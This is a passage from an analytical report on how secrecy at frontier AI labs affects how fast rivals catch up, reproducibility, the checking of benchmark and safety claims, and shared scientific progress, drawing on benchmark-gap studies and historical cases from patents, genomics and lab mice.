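The ministry defends distillation as normal, which doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accepts distillation as a legitimate technique, but objects to labs using it covertly and without permission. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. But it hasn't published these records, so outsiders can't check whether it identified the right labs.

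Even if all the accusations are true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab gained. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. But Epoch AI thinks the 13 million attributed to MiniMax may have yielded 100 billion tokens, while distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. It guesses that distillation lets a lab match a frontier model with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less, and that the lab would still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself.

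Anthropic goes further and claims that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. It gives no figure, and it has a stake in the claim because it supports export controls on chips, which would look less effective if Chinese labs were catching up through their own ideas. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has himself questioned whether the abilities of distilled models will hold up over time.

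### How far behind are open models?

Outsiders can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, though they can't see when one lab learns another's secret. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

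Epoch AI's test for whether an open model has caught up is fairly lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it did better in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate must be higher instead, the gap is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

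Epoch AI had found a gap of three months in October 2025, but that was an average over almost three years, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown by a month since then. Results vary more for particular skills. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes longer gaps for hacking and for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking, using an earlier open model than Epoch AI did.

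| Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 |
| Open and closed models, hacking, AISI, June 2026 model | 4–7 |
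| Open and closed models, hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly, Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a simpler method, which is to measure the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score, such as 50%, to when an open model does. Across 17 benchmarks, this gives about 110 measurements. The gap is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily see in advance, as on public ones. The developers of open models may be tuning them to public tests, or failing to remove the test questions from their training data.

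Some of the difference might come from how people run the private tests, though. Testers often run the models through other hosting companies to keep their questions away from Chinese developers, and these companies' software can make a model perform slightly worse.

Estimates disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models are catching up faster. They divided the field into periods and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. In the reasoning period, this took 8.5 months. In the current period, when labs compete mainly on models that carry out long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

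They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. But there have been only three periods, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. If the current period starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time is six months, a smaller improvement. Open models could also be matching each period's first model sooner while falling further behind the newest one, because OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period.

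### What insiders know

Buck estimated the value of secret information more directly. He asked how many months of future public information and rumours he would need to see to learn as much as he would by working at a frontier lab. His answer was 2.5 months.

This is a personal guess, though he says it is close to the median view of the lab employees he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. The guess applies to an unusually well-connected researcher who wants to make AI safe, so a university lab that hears no gossip would be further behind. He thought the labs' knowledge of how they train models to behave well was more useful for his purposes than their secret algorithms. A competitor trying to build a better model might find the algorithms more useful.

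Employees can't see other labs' secrets, and internal silos hide some of their own lab's. Buck, an outsider, guesses that a technical employee still gets more than half of the information that a lab's chief executive has and outsiders don't. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces labs to release models quickly. He thinks it might then grow a lot if one lab uses AI to speed up its research and pulls ahead, because that lab would have less reason to release its best models.

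### Separating secrecy from everything else

If open models are four months behind, it doesn't follow that secrets last four months. Let s be the months a lab loses because it doesn't know its rivals' methods, and k the months it loses because it has less computing power. Let d be the months it gains through distillation, and b the months it appears to gain by tuning its model to benchmarks. Very roughly, the measured gap is

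s + k − d − b

The gap is 4 months with invented values of either 6, 4, 4 and 2 months or 1, 5, 1 and 1 months. Secrecy delays the follower by 6 months in the first case and 1 month in the second, but we can't distinguish the two cases from benchmark scores alone.

The measured gap also leaves out the time before a release and any models that a lab never releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before the public could use it. Benchmarks can also miss practical differences. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

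GPT-3 is one of the few cases in which the effect of secrecy itself has been estimated. EleutherAI spent more than a year on its smaller open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which it released in February 2022. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would probably have finished about two months sooner (plausibly one to six). Meta had more engineers, so the code would have saved it only about two weeks on OPT-175B, its full-sized copy of GPT-3. A lack of ready-made training data may have delayed EleutherAI by another month. These estimates are informed guesses, but the delays are short compared with the two years between GPT-3 and Meta's copy. Shortages of computing power and of people who could manage very large training runs seem to have mattered more. OpenAI had published much of its method for GPT-3, so secrecy could cause longer delays now.

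Better evidence would come from comparing labs that differ mainly in what they know or copy. ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Comparing its models with those of Chinese labs that did distil could give a rough value for d, if someone could adjust for ByteDance's much larger resources. Another possible test comes from Anthropic, which said in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If distillation is as important as Anthropic claims, and other American labs achieve similar reductions, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind.

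Measuring s itself would require records that only the labs have. An auditor could ask each lab when it first used each of a set of important methods, and whether it discovered the method, read about it or learned it from a new employee. A lab could also choose at random which of its papers to publish immediately and which to hold for six months, then track how soon other labs used each method. So far, labs that delay papers seem to choose the ones they consider most valuable, so a simple comparison of delayed and undelayed papers would mostly reflect that choice rather than the effect of the delay.

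## What secrecy does to reproducibility

AI papers became much easier to reproduce in the same years that frontier labs began to disclose less. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model check all 56,800 papers that appeared at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. They estimate that the share of papers an independent team could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. (The two 64s are a coincidence.)

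Coakley and colleagues didn't rerun any experiments. They borrowed two success rates from an earlier study in which researchers had tried to reproduce papers by hand: 86% for papers with public code and data, and 33% for papers with public data only. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only the data, which gives

0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64

The increase in sharing is much better established than the 2024 reproducibility estimate of 64%. That estimate relies on rates from 6 successes in 7 attempts and 5 in 15, and one more failure among the seven would lower it to about 55%. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, not whether the code worked. In an older study of 601 computer science papers that shared code, researchers could run the code for only 48%.

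These numbers hardly reflect frontier labs' secrecy because a lab that wants to hide a method usually doesn't submit a paper about it. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report itself instead of submitting it. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The papers that companies still publish are at least as well documented as academic ones, possibly because companies now mainly publish work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

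Withholding papers can make a field look more open. If 40 of 100 papers release their code, and companies stop submitting 20 of the papers that don't, the proportion rises from 40% to 50% although nobody has released anything new. This can't explain most of the improvement, since the number of papers with both code and data grew roughly sixtyfold. Researchers who publish at conferences do share more than they used to, but frontier labs now do much of their work outside that system.

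### What an outsider needs to check

How much secrecy matters depends on what a lab is claiming.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A theorem is true | The proof or counterexample |
| A model got a certain score on a benchmark | The same model, the test setup, and evidence that the test questions weren't in the training data |
| A training method makes models better | The data, the code, and enough computing power to train with and without the method |

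A mathematical result can be completely convincing even if nobody outside the lab knows how the model found it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always reverse the first. Alpöge's function turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

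(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can reverse it. Anyone can check the two points with school algebra and the determinant with free software. Mathematicians confirmed the result within a day, according to *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026). It would have been just as easy to confirm if Alpöge had used an internal model that nobody else could run.

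Most proofs are too long to check this way, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intended. Epoch AI tracks solutions to a set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For its own AI attempts, it links to the Lean proof and the full record of the model's work where these are public.

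The record matters because a proof confirms the theorem but not a lab's claims about its model. The proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, what they cost or how much a mathematician helped. A preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* suggested that the model had avoided much of the work on one problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. The answer was right, but it was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author had intended.

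### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and kept nearly all of the problems private so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

Until that day, Epoch AI had not publicly disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email to prevent leaks, while OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

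Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* called the messaging about this set "muddled" because one Epoch AI official had suggested that it already existed. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

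OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post thought the promise didn't cover the main danger. A lab can test dozens of experimental models on the same questions and keep whichever changes raise the score. The questions then influence the final model even though it never trained on them.

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. The discrepancy isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, though. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that OpenAI's figure probably came from a version with more computing power, and that Epoch AI had used a newer set of problems. Both scores could be accurate, but OpenAI's was probably for a system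 that neither customers nor outside testers could use.

Later results also give little reason to suspect that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 of the hardest private problems, and OpenAI has 28 of them. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of those 28 and 5 of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. A model that had memorised the answers would probably have done better on the 28. But the numbers are small and come from a later model, so they aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

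Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42%) in June 2026. Only 12 problems are public, so outside readers couldn't have caught most of the errors. Epoch AI does publish its code, prompt and the limits it sets on each attempt, so outsiders can see how it runs the test.

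Publishing every test question would expose more mistakes but let the questions leak into training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations outside the labs keep private test questions and regularly write new ones. This seems like the best compromise, but readers then have to trust the tester. They can't judge whether they should if the tester's contract keeps secret who paid for the test and who has the answers.

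### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 shows how a lab can get a misleading score without seeing any questions in advance. On the LMArena leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417, putting it in second place. But Meta disclosed only in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and hadn't released. The version that people could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

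LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version differed from the released one. Outsiders could catch the mismatch fairly easily because Meta had released the ordinary version's weights, and anyone could compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. If a lab only sells access to a model, users can't be sure which version they are getting.

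Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before the launch, as Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. But publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, even if each test is fair. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know about all 27 tests.

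### Training methods and fully open models

Claims about training methods are the hardest to check because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which makes independent replication unaffordable. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities shouldn't try to compete with the labs at this scale and should concentrate on judging the quality and origins of research. Universities can do this only if the labs disclose enough of their work to examine.

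Even if a lab published everything about its largest model, almost nobody could afford to repeat the full training run. Researchers could still check the training data for test questions, look for mistakes in the code, or try the method on a smaller model, as the Berkeley team did with DeepSeek's method for about $30. But small experiments can be misleading, because some methods work only at a large scale and others fail there.

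AI agents might reduce the labour of replication, though not the computing power it requires. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed to replicate several results the researchers were confident were sound, so a failed attempt by Faraday isn't good evidence against a paper.

Ai2's full release of Olmo 3 in November 2025 included checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. Researchers outside Ai2 can look up the model's training data, change one step of the training and continue from the checkpoint before it.

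A dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models shows why this is useful. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. This should have taught the model nothing, but its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for the OLMo models they tried.

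Shao and colleagues thought the training had brought out Qwen's existing, helpful habit of reasoning by writing computer code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the test had been in Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 55% of the time. It never did so on a test published after the model's release.

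Alibaba had released Qwen's weights but not its training data, so neither group could check whether the data contained the test questions. With an OLMo model, they could have searched the data, removed any test questions, and trained again to see whether the effect disappeared. The dispute matters beyond this experiment because many researchers had used Qwen to show that their reinforcement learning methods worked, and some of those methods may have done no better than random rewards.

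Researchers can't answer every question about frontier models by studying fully open ones. The largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters. If a method fails on Olmo, a frontier lab can reply that the method works on larger models, and outsiders can't check.

### When a closed model changes or disappears

Secrecy also affects scientists who use a lab's models in their own work but never try to check its claims. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language research from 2018 to June 2026. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

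Of the 20,575 papers that used these companies' closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had since deprecated, meaning replaced or scheduled for retirement. And 34.3% used at least one version that its provider had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, providers had shut down every closed model the researchers used, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

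These papers may still be right. Some may have used the missing model for a minor task, and another model might give the same result. But a later researcher who gets a different result with a newer model can't easily tell whether the original finding was mistaken or the models behave differently.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2024), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If a researcher had reported in March only that "GPT-4" did well on this task, readers could not have reproduced the result three months later.

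OpenAI and other companies now offer dated versions of their models that they say they won't alter, but scientists often don't record which version they used. Of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues found, only 14% gave an exact version. They propose that authors report the version, how they accessed it and when the provider plans to retire it. Authors should also save the model's outputs or repeat the experiment on a named open-weight model. Saved outputs let readers check the analysis, but not put new questions to the model.

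Researchers are responsible for many other failures too. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) looked at 85 software engineering papers from 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with usable code and data, and only five of those were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three.

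Dong and colleagues describe their result as a failure to reproduce any of the 85 studies, which is misleading because they tried only 18. Thirteen of those failed because of missing or broken materials, so they would have been impossible to rerun even if OpenAI had preserved every model.

Open-weight models largely solve the problem of disappearing models, because researchers can keep a copy. More than half of the papers since 2023 used at least one, but the median size of those models was only 8 billion parameters. A small university group can therefore choose between a small model that it can preserve and a more capable one that its provider may withdraw. Governments can also suspend access to a model, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable in 2026.

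### Evidence for safety claims

Reproducibility matters most when a lab uses a test to justify releasing a model that could be dangerous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current standards for being stricter about low-stakes claims than high-stakes ones. A researcher who claims a slightly better score on an image recognition test usually has to share code, but a lab doesn't have to publish its test questions, its scoring rules or its reason for choosing a particular danger threshold when it claims that its model wouldn't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

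A May 2026 paper proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, require authors to list every safety claim they make about a frontier model. Authors would have to state which version they tested and under what conditions, since the model a lab tests may have different safeguards from the one customers use. The claims they could make would depend on how much evidence they shared.

| Who can see the evidence | When authors could use this option | What they could claim |
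|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Publication wouldn't materially increase the risk of harm | Anything the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Publication would be dangerous, but private review is possible | Strong claims, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Even private review isn't feasible | Background only, not that a model is safe enough to release |

Some safety tests may be too dangerous to publish. A lab could, for example, show its biological weapons questions to a few experts, who would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If it couldn't show the questions to anyone, it could still mention the test but couldn't use it to conclude that the risk was low.

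Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the panel could be hard to run because few people are qualified and many of them have worked with the labs. They suggest limiting it to academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and barring members from reviewing work by anyone they have collaborated with in the past five years. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference.

The rules might not cover the claims that matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect labs to comply because peer review makes the labs' work more credible to governments. But labs make most of their important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they publish themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment with key sections redacted. A NeurIPS rule would apply to either document only if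 Anthropic submitted it to the conference.

They also cite the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 as a successful precedent, but Coakley and colleagues found no good evidence that such checklists sped up improvements in documentation. Across seven kinds of documentation at five conferences, improvement was faster in only 15 of the 35 cases after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guidance.

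The proposed limits on what authors can conclude would go further than a checklist, because a lab that withheld its evidence could claim less. A government could apply the same limits when deciding how much weight to give system cards, without waiting for labs to submit their safety claims to a conference.

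## What secrecy does to shared scientific progress

When labs keep their methods and results secret, outsiders can't improve on them, and other labs repeat the same experiments, including the failed ones. Fewer people can take a finding in a direction its discoverers didn't think of, and students learn older methods than the ones the labs use. But companies may do more research if they can keep the results to themselves, so secrecy doesn't necessarily slow a field down overall.

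### Three labs and 120 ideas

Suppose three labs have the same list of 120 ideas for improving their models, and each can afford to test 40. Each lab picks its 40 at random and keeps the results secret. Any one lab has a two-thirds chance of skipping a given idea, so the number of ideas that at least one lab tests is, on average,

120 × (1 − (2/3)³) ≈ 84

The other 36 or so experiments repeat another lab's work, and each lab knows only its own 40 results. If the labs divide the list and share their results, all three get all 120 for the same money.

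| How the labs work | Ideas each lab knows about | Ideas at least one lab has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random, keep results secret | 40 | 84 |
| Choose at random, share results | 84 | 84 |
| Divide the list, keep results secret | 40 | 120 |
| Divide the list, share results | 120 | 120 |

Ordinary publication moves the labs from the first row to the second. To reach the last row, they also have to agree on who tests what, and scientists in open fields don't usually do that either.

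The difference can matter a lot if good ideas combine. Suppose six of the 120 ideas work, and each reduces the computing power needed to train a model by 20%. A secretive lab finds two of them on average and needs 64% of the original computing power (0.8²). A lab that knows all six needs only 26% (0.8⁶), so the secretive lab uses about 2.4 times as much computing power to train the same model.

The other 114 ideas failed, and researchers rarely publish failures even when they are free to. So if the labs went back to publishing as they did in the 2010s, they would probably save less than these numbers imply.

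Researchers at real labs have read many of the same papers and probably find the same ideas promising, so they duplicate more work than they would if they chose ideas at random. If all three labs picked the same 40 ideas, nobody would test the other 80. But each lab also learns something about what the others have tried through gossip and job changes.

Some duplication is useful because experiments can mislead. Suppose one test in five gives the wrong answer. If only one lab tests each idea, about 24 of the 120 shared results are wrong, and all three labs believe them. If all three labs test the same idea and accept the majority result, the error rate falls from 20% to about 10%. Secretive labs miss this benefit because they don't compare results. But secrecy also means that when one lab wrongly rejects a good idea, the others may still try it.

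A more serious objection is that the example assumes labs do the same amount of research whether or not they share it. If Arrow was right that companies invest less when rivals get the results for free, sharing would reduce the number of tests. If each lab cut back from 40 tests to fewer than about 28, the three would jointly cover fewer ideas than they did in secret. At 20 tests each, they would cover only 60 ideas between them, although each lab would still know more than before. If being able to keep its findings secret led each lab to test 100 ideas, each would know 100 and the three together would cover about 119. The harm from secrecy therefore depends mostly on how much extra research it prompts, which only evidence can settle.

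### Patents, genes and mice

The benefit of sharing is hard to measure because important discoveries attract more follow-up work whether or not they are easy to use. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which access changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to a discovery's importance.

The case closest to real secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The applications covered fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and an inventor who disclosed one could go to prison for two years. The office lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared secret patents from each year with ordinary patents of the same type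 and age, and looked at whether later patents cited them.

Among companies without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work without permanently preventing it. Gross found no such effect in the full sample or among companies with contracts. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, for example with military suppliers. This may be why secrecy did them less harm, though having the government as a customer could also explain the difference. The finding is modest evidence for letting several organisations share research behind one security barrier.

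The orders also did other harm. Companies that received many of them moved their patenting into other subjects, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The chemical company Du Pont used almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. But the orders did keep the inventions secret, as the government wanted. New words from the titles of secret patents spread through other patents and books only after the orders ended.

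An AI lab chooses what to hide and can still sell the resulting model, whereas many of the wartime companies lost both their patent rights and their sales. Some of those companies probably gave up on a subject because they couldn't make money from it, which has no real equivalent at OpenAI or Anthropic. The citation result is more relevant because it concerns what other inventors did. But patent examiners added most of these citations, so they show that someone later invented something similar, not that the inventor had learned from the original.

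The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a company sequencing the same genome, published a draft in 2001 but charged drug companies between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data and required a licence for any commercial discovery. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera had restricted. Scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals used 3% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, so Williams also compared the Celera genes that became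 free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. The extra year of restrictions led to the loss of about a year of research, and knowledge of the second group had not caught up by the end of the period she studied. Across her methods, the restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%.

Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for free in non-commercial research. This makes the case more like a downloadable model whose licence limits commercial use than a hidden training method. A hidden method might do more damage because nobody outside the lab can use it at all.

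Celera is also a good example of rivalry speeding up research. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and many observers credited the competition. Williams measured the harm Celera's restrictions did after the company had sequenced the genes, but not the benefit of getting the whole genome sooner, which could have been larger than the harm.

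The example of laboratory mice shows more clearly who benefits from access. DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice and placed strict conditions on academics' use of them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these conditions. Researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

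*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to the papers that had introduced 2,171 kinds of mice, of which the agreements covered 130. Citations to the papers on those 130 rose by 30% relative to the rest, with an increase of 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the paper before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The newcomers also used the mice to study new subjects, which Murray and colleagues measured by counting keywords that had never appeared in work on the same mouse.

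In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that scientists did not create fewer new mice once everyone could use them cheaply. A fall would have suggested that openness discourages invention. But many of these scientists worked at universities, where they could earn recognition for a new mouse without selling it. A company that spends a billion dollars on an AI model might react differently.

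In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied collections of cells and microbes that biologists use in experiments. They compared 108 published articles whose materials had moved from less accessible collections into a large public one with 108 similar articles whose materials had not moved. Citations rose by between 57% and 135% after the move, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The gain was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones.

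These articles were already public, so the increase shows how much publication can leave out when readers can't get the materials. The closest equivalent in AI is the difference between releasing a paper alone and releasing it with the weights, data and code. Part of the increase may be due to quality control rather than access, because the public collection also certifies its materials. Certification matters in this field because dozens of supposedly different cell lines turned out to be contaminated with cells from one patient, Henrietta Lacks.

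All of these studies may overstate the benefit of openness, because scientists can switch subjects without doing more research. Suppose two kinds of mice are each used in 100 papers a year, and when the second becomes free, scientists use it instead of the first for 13 papers. The second is now used in 113 papers and the first in 87, a 30% advantage for the open mouse, but the total is still 200. This objection applies less to the results on new topics, which suggest that scientists did different work rather than the same work with another mouse.

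### Who could use the labs' methods

Cheap access was enough to bring new researchers into mouse genetics, but many AI researchers couldn't use a frontier lab's methods at full scale even if they knew them. Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online.

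*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Academics still led about three quarters of them. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only 13% dealt with pretraining, the stage that needs the most computing power. Almost half were about running finished models, and most of the rest were about adapting them. They used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often.

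Academic research on AI has come to depend on what companies release. A student with a model's weights and four GPUs can study how the model behaves or train it a little further, but has to rely on what the developer publishes to learn how to build a similar one. This makes the most expensive experiments the most valuable to share. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the Chinchilla scaling laws, which no university could have afforded, and anyone could use the result once DeepMind published it.

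It isn't clear how much academics lose by having less computing power. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, but richer institutions also have better-known researchers. A later study of language-processing papers reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Citation counts may also miss some of the loss, because they exclude pretraining papers that academics couldn't write for lack of computing power.

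Secrecy didn't create this gap, and publishing every method would not close it. Public computing helps somewhat. Allen and Taufer report that a pilot for a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in the United States in its first two and a half years. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems.

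### When researchers leave universities

Researchers are also moving to the companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that about 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into industry. Pay is an obvious reason. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). The essay also cites a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as average researchers with ten years' experience.

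Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021. They found that those who moved to industry went on to publish less cited, less novel and less "disruptive" work, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of such studies. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it instead of the older work it built on. Companies may steer researchers towards narrower problems. They may also keep their best work secret and publish only the rest, which the study could not rule out because it covered only published papers.

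How much these moves harm shared research depends on how much the companies let researchers publish. When a professor joined Google in 2015, the university lost a teacher, but other scientists could still read most of the professor's papers. A professor who joins a secretive lab today may stop publishing almost entirely, so students elsewhere lose both the teacher and the papers. A new employee at a frontier lab can probably learn faster than anyone at a university, but the labs hire few people, and those people can't pass on much of what they learn.

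*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of main AI conference papers with funding from large technology companies has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged with such papers more. So academics are still following industry research, but a smaller and more selected part of it.

### China's open labs

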